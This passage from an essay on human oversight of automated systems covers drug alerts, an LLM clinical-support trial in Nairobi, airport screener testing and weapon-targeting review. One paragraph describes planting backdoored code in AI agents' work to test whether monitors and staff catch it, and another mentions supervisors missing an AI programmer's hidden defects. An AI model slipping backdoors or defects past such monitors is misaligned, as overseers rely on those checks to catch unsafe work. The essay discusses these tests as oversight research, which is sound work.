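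The trial also doesn't isolate the effect of removing alerts. Five of the units already had interaction alerts and replaced a longer list with a shorter one, while the other four got interaction alerts for the first time. A hospital with too many alerts therefore can't assume that removing some would alone bring the full 12%. Still, the result agrees with the broader evidence. *Making Healthcare Safer IV* found that improved or targeted medication software was associated with fewer medication errors and fewer adverse drug events, and rated the strength of that evidence as moderate.

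### Checking the patient's own results

Laboratory results can make alerts more accurate without raising the threshold for showing them. Some drug pairs are dangerous mainly because they raise potassium in the blood, which can disturb the heart's rhythm. Software that can read the patient's latest potassium level can interrupt the doctor only when that level is already high.

One hospital did this and cut its potassium alerts from 1,461 to 89, while the share that doctors accepted rose from 24% to 88%. Doctors still accepted fewer alerts in total, about 80 instead of about 360. Most of the alerts they no longer accepted probably concerned patients with safe potassium levels, who were spared a needless change of treatment. But the blood test is done before the new drug takes effect, so a filter like this is safe only if somebody repeats the test afterwards.

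Giving doctors better information can raise the override rate. In a randomised trial in primary care, researchers added the patient's potassium level to the alert, and doctors accepted fewer of the alerts when the level was low. They were right to be less worried about those patients, so the change was an improvement, but it would look like a failure if judged only by the override rate.

Timing can help too. *The Impact of Customized Screening Intervals* (2024) describes an attempt to replace Leuven's crude time window with windows adjusted to the drugs. Another hospital combined adjusted windows with severity tiers, patient data and a clearer display. Acceptance at the time of prescribing quadrupled, even though the number of alerts rose from 1,087 to 2,630 over periods of equal length. This suggests that doctors can tolerate more alerts if the alerts are better, but it was only a before-and-after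 comparison, and the hospital changed too much at once to tell which part worked.

### Sending alerts to a pharmacist

A hospital can also show doctors fewer warnings by sending some to the pharmacists who verify their orders. Pharmacists know more about drug interactions than most doctors, and they aren't defending their own prescriptions.

*The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a 2013 review, found benefits in all five pharmacy studies it examined. In one, pharmacies dispensed eight critical drug pairs 31% less often after the alerts began (confidence interval roughly 13% to 50%). In a randomised trial of alerts sent to pharmacists and based on laboratory results, patients got an unsuitable drug or dose in 33% of the cases studied, compared with 49% under usual care. This effect is one of the larger ones in this literature and again came from alerts that used patient data.

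A warning can also go to both doctors and pharmacists. *Impact of automated pop-up alerts on simultaneous prescriptions* tested this at one hospital for certain antimicrobial drugs prescribed with metals such as iron or magnesium, which can stop the body absorbing the drug. The doctors' alert reduced these prescriptions, but many still went through. A second alert in the pharmacy's software led pharmacists to query more of them.

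The main drawback is the time pharmacists spend reviewing overrides. At Leuven, they rarely saw a need to step in. Figures from Van De Sijpe and colleagues imply that a pharmacist reviewed about 39 overrides for each change a doctor accepted. Most reviews were presumably quick, but a small hospital may not have anyone to do them at night.

Bad alerts don't become more useful when they are sent to pharmacists instead of doctors. At one hospital, pharmacists accepted only 4.9% of interaction alerts, a rate similar to that of doctors. Their acceptance rose to 15.6% after the hospital deactivated some of the alerts.

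### Blocking the order

The most forceful remedy is a hard stop, which prevents the doctor from placing the order. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a randomised trial of a near-absolute block at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. The trial concerned warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic containing the sulfamethoxazole from the opening example.

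Nearly 2,000 trainee doctors and nurse practitioners took part, starting in August 2006. Half kept the existing arrangement, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the risk of bleeding. The others saw a window warning that combining warfarin with the antibiotic was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. For clinicians ordering warfarin, the window displayed an instruction to stop the antibiotic first. Clinicians who wanted the antibiotic had to phone the pharmacy or enter one specific reason, preventing a type of pneumonia. They entered that reason for only seven alerts.

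With the block in place, clinicians responded as intended, by not reordering the drug within ten minutes, after 57% of the 194 alerts. In the comparison group, where the software silently recorded 148 orders that would have triggered an alert, the figure was 13.5%. This difference may exaggerate the benefit, because a pharmacist's phone call could easily come after the ten minutes were up. Intended responses to the block were also most common in the first three months and then steadily declined.

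The researchers checked every month for patients who had missed treatment they needed, and found four. One got the antibiotic three days late, and another, who was critically ill, didn't get it to prevent infection. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. None appeared to suffer an infection or a clot as a result, but the university's ethics board ended the trial about a month early. Before the trial, the board had been so sure the block would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the comparison group was ethical.

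There were four delays in needed treatment, compared with about 85 more good responses than the comparison group's rate would have produced. But the 194 alerts concerned only 52 patients, because clinicians often triggered the alert repeatedly for the same patient. If the four patients with delays were among those 52, about one patient in 13 was affected. A block also discourages doctors from giving both drugs with precautions, which is sometimes the right answer.

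The board may still have made the wrong decision. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the block's benefits outweighed its harms, because nobody had reviewed the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many bled. The trial included a monthly search for harm from stopped orders, but no equivalent search for harm from orders that went through. A cautious board with data only on the harm from stopped orders would probably end almost any block that was effective at preventing them from going through.

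A hard stop makes sense for a drug combination that is almost never acceptable, provided there is a fast way to override it in the rare exception. Warfarin and this antibiotic don't quite qualify. The alerts that used to be hard stops in Edrees and colleagues' study seem much better candidates.

### Filtering with machine learning

Machine learning can also help alerts distinguish dangerous orders from safe ones. The software learns from past records what doctors usually prescribe for similar patients and flags orders that look unusual, rather than looking up pairs of drugs in a table.

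Sheba Medical Center in Israel uses a commercial system of this kind called MedAware. According to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, MedAware produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older software, the alerts were five times more clinically relevant, and they "caused over 8 times as many prescribing changes".

The last figure probably means that doctors were eight times as likely to change a prescription after each alert, not that MedAware caused eight times as many changes in total. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* reports that doctors on a hospital ward changed the prescription after 43% of MedAware's alerts, which would put the old rate at around 5%. If the figure were a total, then because MedAware gave a hundredth as many alerts, doctors would have changed a prescription after only about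 one in 1,900 of the old ones. If it is a rate per alert, MedAware's alerts led to only about a twelfth as many changes overall.

That wouldn't make MedAware a failure, because the two systems detect different problems. In a study at two Boston medical centres, MedAware generated 10,668 alerts, 68% of which the existing software would not have generated. Reviewers judged about 80% of a random sample clinically valid. So MedAware seems to catch errors that a table of drug pairs misses, which is a good reason to add it. But a hospital that replaced its table with MedAware would have to check which known interactions were no longer being caught.

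A high acceptance rate can also include corrections that don't change which drug the patient gets. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* tested MedGuard, which checks whether a patient's drugs match the diagnoses on record. It raised alerts for 2.3% of 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 57% of the alerts. Some of those doctors changed an unsuitable prescription, but others only added a missing diagnosis to the record. The study had no comparison group.

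Researchers are also trying to reduce unnecessary allergy warnings with software that reads doctors' notes on a patient's past reactions. A prototype called HELIOT did better than conventional rules, but only on invented patients, as *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* notes. Such software would be particularly useful if it could recognise that a patient labelled as allergic has since taken a similar drug safely. But if it could also change the label in the record, a mistake would silently remove every later warning based on that label.

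### Penda Health's graded warnings

The largest test of warnings written by a language model took place at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, AI Consult, which covers the whole visit instead of only drug interactions. Whenever a clinician finishes a section of the patient's record, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the notes and returns one of three colours. Green means no concern, yellow offers advice the clinician can ignore, and red opens a window the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician always makes the final decision.

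The designers had to solve several of the problems that drug alerts have. They first ran the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back, so they moved the check earlier. Red warnings about incomplete patient histories were reasonable but appeared too often. The designers made the rule more lenient because a stricter one would have demanded more change than the clinics could manage.

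Penda randomly assigned half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to see the warnings. For the other half, the software recorded the warnings without showing them. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits. This rate is high because the panel found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool.

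The warnings achieved little until Penda worked on getting clinicians to use them. Managers tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved, which is close to an override rate. In the first weeks, that share was 35% to 40% whether or not clinicians could see the warnings. Penda then made the software faster and more reliable, sent respected colleagues to coach clinicians, and showed each clinician how they ranked against their peers. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% afterwards.

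Clinicians also seem to have learned from the warnings. The share of visits in which the first warning in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the warnings, and hardly changed among those who didn't. If a doctor learns from a drug alert and stops ordering a bad combination, that alert no longer appears in the statistics. The remaining alerts could then have a higher override rate, even though prescribing has improved.

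Some of the improvement at Penda may be better record-keeping, though, because the doctors on the panel judged the visits from the notes alone. GPT-4o also receives only the notes, so a clinician can clear a red warning by writing more, and clinicians with the tool did write longer notes. The largest improvement was a 32% fall in history-taking errors, where fuller notes would help a clinician's score the most. OpenAI also paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the panel.

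The colours were informative but far from perfect. This table gives the share of visits in which the panel found an error, according to the last colour the software assigned:

| Type of error | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The colour was useless for tests but separated good visits from bad ones reasonably well for treatment. Even so, a third of the treatment plans marked green contained an error according to the panel, so a clinician who took green as a guarantee would be relying on the software far too much. Some of the apparent misses may be the panel's mistakes, because two of its doctors rating the same visit agreed only weakly on whether there was an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). GPT-4o is also well behind today's models, and a newer one might do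 better.

The tool lengthened the median visit from 13.0 to 16.4 minutes. It prevented one treatment error in every 14 visits, so preventing each one took roughly 48 minutes of clinicians' time, although that time also prevented other kinds of errors. This may well be worth it, but a clinic already at capacity would have to see fewer patients or hire more staff.

### Did the patients get better?

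Neither the 2025 study nor a later randomised trial of AI Consult found that patients did measurably better. In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said about a week later that they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians didn't have it. Chance could explain the difference, and fewer than two in five patients answered.

Patients' own reports may be a poor guide. Of those who had received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% looked for care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suspect that patients were happier when they got the medicines they thought they needed.

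Staff also filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. In both cases the software had produced red warnings that might have helped. One patient's clinician was in the group that couldn't see them. The other patient, an infant with low oxygen, died early in the study, when red warnings didn't always appear on the screen. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but in three cases it failed to suggest something safer. In one of those, a woman in early pregnancy was taking a drug she should have avoided.

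The randomised trial followed in June 2026, with 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports better notes and treatment plans, and lower spending on antibiotics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which also wasn't statistically significant. That figure doesn't match the raw rates and may come from a statistical adjustment.

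Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings and judged more than 90% safe and appropriate, according to the medical publisher epocrates. Vyonne Njeri, a clinician at Penda, told NPR that the recommendations were helpful about half the time and rarely wrong. One led her to listen to a baby's heart and find a probable defect, which a specialist confirmed.

A case like that barely changes the average outcome, however much it matters to the family, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's leaders, estimates that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. That is more than three times the combined number in the eight drug-alert studies that Holbrook and colleagues found.

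## How can human review be tested and adjusted in weapons and in medicine?

Few health systems could enrol the 139,000 people that Mateen thinks a trial of patient outcomes would need, and no army will randomise its strikes. Health systems and armies could test their reviewers more cheaply by giving them cases with known answers and counting the errors they catch. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for more than two decades.

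### Fake guns in real luggage

Airports call the method threat image projection. Software superimposes a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb on the image of a passenger's real bag. Screeners who suspect a threat press a button and learn at once whether it was fake. If it was, they inspect the bag again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag or test it for explosives. According to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000), the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced the technology to make screeners more diligent and to record their responses. The fakes also make threats appear more often, which should help because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

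Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport put a fake in 2.9% of bags. Screeners' scores distinguished better screeners from worse ones reasonably well after roughly 100 fakes each, and were reliable enough to justify consequences such as compulsory retraining after about 200. The average screener saw 345 in half a year.

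The scores also predicted the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint. But screeners found only 79% of those items, a smaller share than they found of the fakes. Some of the fakes look unrealistic and are too easy to spot. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing screeners, or for seeing whether they improve, than for estimating what share of real bombs a screener would find.

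A screener who rejected every bag would find every fake threat, so a test should also measure needless rejections. To do that, an airport would have to show screeners images of complete bags that it knows to be harmless. Counting the real bags they reject wouldn't work, because many of those break other rules, such as the limit on liquids.

### From bags to nominations

An army could insert test nominations into its officers' work, some deliberately wrong and some known to be sound. This would give two figures for each officer:

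catch rate = wrong nominations rejected ÷ wrong nominations inserted

false rejection rate = sound nominations rejected ÷ sound nominations inserted

These figures would distinguish an officer who catches half of the errors from one who rejects nominations at random, even if both rejected the same share of nominations overall. But the test needs many wrong nominations to be precise. A catch rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way if it is based on 100 wrong nominations, and about 22 points if it is based on 20.

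Speed and confidence are easier to measure than accuracy, but they can be misleading. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people checking the work of a computer-operating AI find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people supervised an AI programmer. They were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of ones that could expose a particular fault. Logs of an officer's clicks can show that the officer never opened the evidence, but not that the officer understood it.

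Test cases can also measure the whole review process, including the automated checks. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies plant flaws in the work of their AI agents, such as code with a hidden backdoor, and measure the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the staff. If a targeting system's own checks caught 80% of planted errors and officers caught half of the rest, 10% would get through.

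The main weakness of such a test is that it covers only the kinds of error somebody thought to insert, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out. An army that had tested its officers on mislabelled trucks would not have known whether they would notice that a military site had become a school.

### Live targeting or exercises?

Testing reviewers with fake items is riskier in live targeting than in airport screening, where a fake gun causes a delay of a few seconds. A fake nomination could pull a drone away from a real task, or lead to an actual strike if the software failed to withdraw it in time. The risk is even clearer in air defence, where a fake missile track could recreate the accident in which a Patriot battery fired at a missile that did not exist and hit an F/A-18. Crews who knew about the tests might also dismiss a real missile as a fake.

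Live testing would be slow as well. If 3% of nominations were tests, an officer would have to review more than 3,300 nominations to see 100 tests. At 20 nominations a day, that would take over five months.

Exercises avoid these dangers because no weapon is connected. An army could mix invented target nominations with old ones that investigators have since resolved, including cases like the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, where the database was wrong. Within days, it could measure how often reviewers catch bad nominations and how often they reject good ones.

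But people in an exercise know that nobody will die, and they may be looking for traps, so their catch rate is probably higher than it would be in a war. Airports face a similar problem and use more than one type of test. Buser and colleagues advise them to keep running covert tests, partly because screeners may assume a bag is safe once they learn it contains no fake threat. An army could similarly add unannounced test cases to routine planning, well before anyone assigns a weapon, and make a second officer responsible for removing them.

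Exercises could replace most live testing, but only if someone acts on the results. Patriot's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly in many exercises before 2003, and the Army still used it in combat.

### Changing how officers review targets

If officers do badly on these tests, an army could change how they work. Other fields have tried several such changes, but no published trial appears to have tested any of them in real weapon review.

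One adjustment is to have analysts record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This helped modestly in experiments with radiologists, but in experiments with mock criminal cases most of the benefit disappeared once people saw the machine's answer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI-written software, nevertheless proposes it as a condition of effective review. For weapons, it may be more useful as a way to measure the machine's influence. If analysts first judged a sample of objects without the machine's labels, the army could see how often the labels changed their minds.

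Officers could also spend more time on doubtful cases. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which a machine gives a set of answers that is very likely to include the right one. If the set contains only one answer, the machine acts on it without a person. If it contains several, a person chooses among them. In some classification tasks, limiting people to the machine's set made the joint decisions more accurate.

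A machine's output can look certain and still be wrong. The Patriot display showed a clear symbol for a missile, and the record for the school in Minab reportedly listed it as a military site. An army should therefore also select cases by the harm a mistake would do, for instance by giving a longer review to every building where people may live or work. This is a proposal for weapon review, but hospitals already apply the idea when they rank drug alerts by severity.

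### Limits on caseload

Huegli and colleagues note that European rules require airport screeners to spend at least 10 minutes away from X-ray images after about 20 minutes of viewing them. The evidence for this limit is thin. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* says that researchers know little about how screeners' performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more fake threats after ten minutes. Detection fell by only 2% at first, but the decline sped up as the shift went on.

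A limit for targeting would have to cover the number of cases as well as the hours. If officers worked eight-hour shifts under the airport rule and spent ten minutes on each nomination, each could review 32 in a shift, and a thousand nominations would take about 31 officer-shifts. That is more people than the 20 or so in the Army's targeting exercises, but a small fraction of the more than 2,000 in the 2003 cell they matched. An army could therefore do a good deal of careful review and still keep most of the staff savings from the software.

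### Five seconds to decide

Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst, proposes a legal minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to kill and the attack. Her argument in ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* relies mainly on studies of drivers taking back control from self-driving cars. Drivers given less than about three seconds couldn't understand even the basics of the situation, and extra time kept helping them up to about seven seconds.

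Those studies reasonably suggest that two seconds is too short, but they don't show that five is enough. A driver has to notice what is on the road, whereas an officer may have to work out who is inside a building. The reported Lavender reviews took 20 seconds, four times the proposed minimum, and critics still called them a rubber stamp. Viteznik also cites the Tornado shootdown and says the operator had less than ten seconds. The British inquiry's summary put the crew's time at about a minute, which still didn't prevent the shootdown.

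The military objection is that an enemy whose weapons don't wait would gain an advantage. US General Terrence O'Shaughnessy made a similar argument about speed in 2020, when he told senators that people should supervise more systems without taking part in each decision so that the military could operate "at the speed of relevance" (quoted in DiNapoli, *The End of the Loop*, 2026).

Viteznik's proposal largely avoids this objection. It exempts defences against incoming rockets and missiles, where waiting could be fatal, and lets commanders waive the delay when they need to. When a strike on a building isn't urgent, a five-second delay does almost no harm. But the exemptions also exclude many of the cases in which time pressure is worst, and commanders would be most tempted to use the waiver when they are rushed. The rule would still prevent bulk approvals like Cigna's, which took 1.2 seconds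 per claim, but it couldn't make anyone use the five seconds to look at the evidence.

### A second source

Another way to catch errors is to require a second check. The European Union's AI Act does this for some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it (text reproduced in Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*). Police and border agencies can be exempt if the rule is considered disproportionate under the law.

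Whether a second reviewer helps depends on what they look at. If two officers each catch half of all errors, independently of each other, a quarter get through. But if both read the same outdated record, the second catches nothing the first missed. A recent photograph or a call to someone who knows the area could therefore help more than another signature.

Airports already follow this principle when they open a suspicious bag or swab it for explosives, because the search provides information the X-ray didn't. For weapons, a mandatory second source in this form is only a proposal, although targeting staff presumably consult several sources for many strikes. If the accounts of the Minab strike are right, this requirement would have been the most useful of these changes there. In air defence, there may be no time to find a second source unless the equipment provides it automatically, so it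 mattered a great deal that the Patriot battery had not loaded the second identification code.

### Why more warnings could backfire

Maven now warns officers about some possible mistakes, and one good warning might have saved the school in Minab. But each new warning will also produce false alarms. Suppose an army adds five warnings, covering old records, nearby civilians and similar problems, and each goes off for 10% of sound nominations. If the false alarms are independent, 41% of sound nominations will trigger at least one. Officers would soon learn, as doctors have with drug alerts, that most warnings need no action.

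The warnings could also distract people from other problems, as the misplaced red frames did when they made airport screeners miss knives. People may also ignore the warnings, as they reportedly did before the Minab strike.

An army could avoid much of this by fixing the cause of a warning before an officer sees the nomination. If the latest photograph of a site is three years old, the software could hold the nomination until someone supplies a newer one. This hard stop would need a quick exception for emergencies, and planners might upload a useless photograph just to clear it. The army could use inserted cases to check whether planners do this.

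### When medical software proposes the answer

Hospitals face the opposite risk as their software moves from warning about doctors' decisions to proposing diagnoses, notes and orders. A rising acceptance rate is usually a good sign for drug alerts, but for proposals it can mean that doctors have stopped checking them.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing how often reviewers override a machine with the machine's measured error rate. It argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". Suppose software drafts 1,000 orders, 50 of them wrong, and doctors reject 30. The doctors have signed at least 20 wrong orders, and more if any of the rejected orders were correct. The comparison can prove that errors are getting through, but matching rates wouldn't prove that the review is good.

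*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots of AI-written replies to patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. This is reassuring, but a clinician may rewrite a draft because it is too long and still miss a factual error in it.

Hospitals are also trying to measure errors directly. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used software that listened to appointments and drafted 7,545 notes. They formally checked 356 for omissions, invented content and other errors, and rated how much harm each error could do. In a planned study, *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, the treating doctor will complete an inventory of seven types of error for every AI-written discharge document.

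Both methods require more thought than a click on "Approve". But they count only the errors that doctors notice, and doctors can start filling in an inventory without much thought. A hospital could check for both problems by planting errors in a few documents and having a colleague withdraw those documents before they reach a patient. For orders and diagnoses, it would be safer to use invented patients. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* is a useful model because the study was designed to measure whether AI improved physicians' diagnoses and how often physicians submitted the AI's wrong diagnoses.

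### Regulating the whole system

Lawmakers often respond to a fallible machine by requiring a person to supervise it. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering shorthand for lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Adding a person can produce new errors, even though the aim is to combine the machine's speed and consistency with the person's skill in unusual situations. In 16 known crashes, Tesla's Autopilot switched itself off less than a second before impact, leaving the driver formally in control but unable to do anything useful.

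Making people more suspicious doesn't solve this either. The captain of the destroyer USS John McCain distrusted its faulty navigation system and ran it in manual mode, without knowing that this turned off several safeguards. In 2017 the ship collided with another vessel and ten sailors died.

Crootof and colleagues argue that the law should instead define the person's role and regulate everything needed to perform it, including the software, training, workload and management. Their most detailed example is American railway rules. These require designers of automatic train controls to allow for the limits of human memory and attention, and to give operators enough warning before they must act. Companies must also write down their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with what happens in service.

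Applied to weapons, this would require an army to state what errors an officer should catch, provide the information needed to catch them, and test whether officers do. Showing that an officer approved each strike wouldn't be enough to satisfy the law. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, similarly objects that "human in the loop" sets no minimum quality for the person's involvement. He wants the Pentagon to require meaningful human control at several stages of a system's development and use.

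Testing whether reviewers detect wrong outputs is much better than counting their signatures, but it is expensive and hard to enforce. Langer and colleagues compare two ways of checking whether a company has complied with the AI Act's requirements for human oversight. A checklist can establish that there is a stop button and that staff have had training, while a test can establish whether staff detect wrong outputs. The test takes experts and time, however, and nobody knows how often to repeat it after the software or staff change. Armed forces pose a further problem because they largely approve their own weapons and keep the results secret, whereas a railway company answers to an outside regulator.

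### Should ineffective review go?

If tests show that reviewers catch almost no errors, an institution could remove them. Sterz and colleagues summarise critics' arguments that little evidence shows people reliably improve a machine's decisions, and that their presence can make a flawed system look legitimate. Crootof and colleagues accept that making a person effective in this role may not be worth the effort. They cite the legal scholar Orly Lobel, who would prohibit people from intervening in some decisions where they would add errors or bias.

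Some reviews can be replaced with better ones. Huegli and colleagues suggest that airports consider sending every bag flagged by the explosives software straight to a second check, without asking the first screener whether the flag is right. The screener could no longer dismiss a correct warning, and staff would get new information by searching the bag or testing it for explosives. This would mean more searches, because the software flags some harmless bags.

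One reply is that even a less accurate person can catch what the machine misses. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz, quoted in Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, imagines software that finds 95% of lung nodules and radiologists who find 90%. The radiologists would still find some of the 5% that the software misses, because people and software make different mistakes. This is a good argument only if the radiologists examine the scans themselves instead of just confirming the software's findings. A hospital could find out by testing its radiologists on scans that the software gets wrong.

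*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues instead that people need to supervise AI systems while they carry out tasks with many steps, because testing before release can't cover everything the systems might do and reviewing only the finished output misses errors. This supports keeping people involved, but not necessarily keeping a final approval step when they have no means of checking what they approve.

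Crootof and colleagues list purposes a reviewer may have besides catching errors or being accountable, including slowing the process down. An officer who never finds a mistake still limits how many strikes an army can carry out in a day, though a direct limit on strikes would do this more reliably. As for accountability, Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm creates an illusion of human control.

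Removing an ineffective check is much easier to justify for drug alerts than for weapon approvals. A doctor still chooses the drug after a hospital switches off a useless alert, but a weapon may fire on the machine's output alone if an army removes an officer's approval. Evidence that the officer catches no errors doesn't show that the machine is accurate enough to operate without that approval. If it isn't, the army should improve the review or stop using the machine to choose targets.
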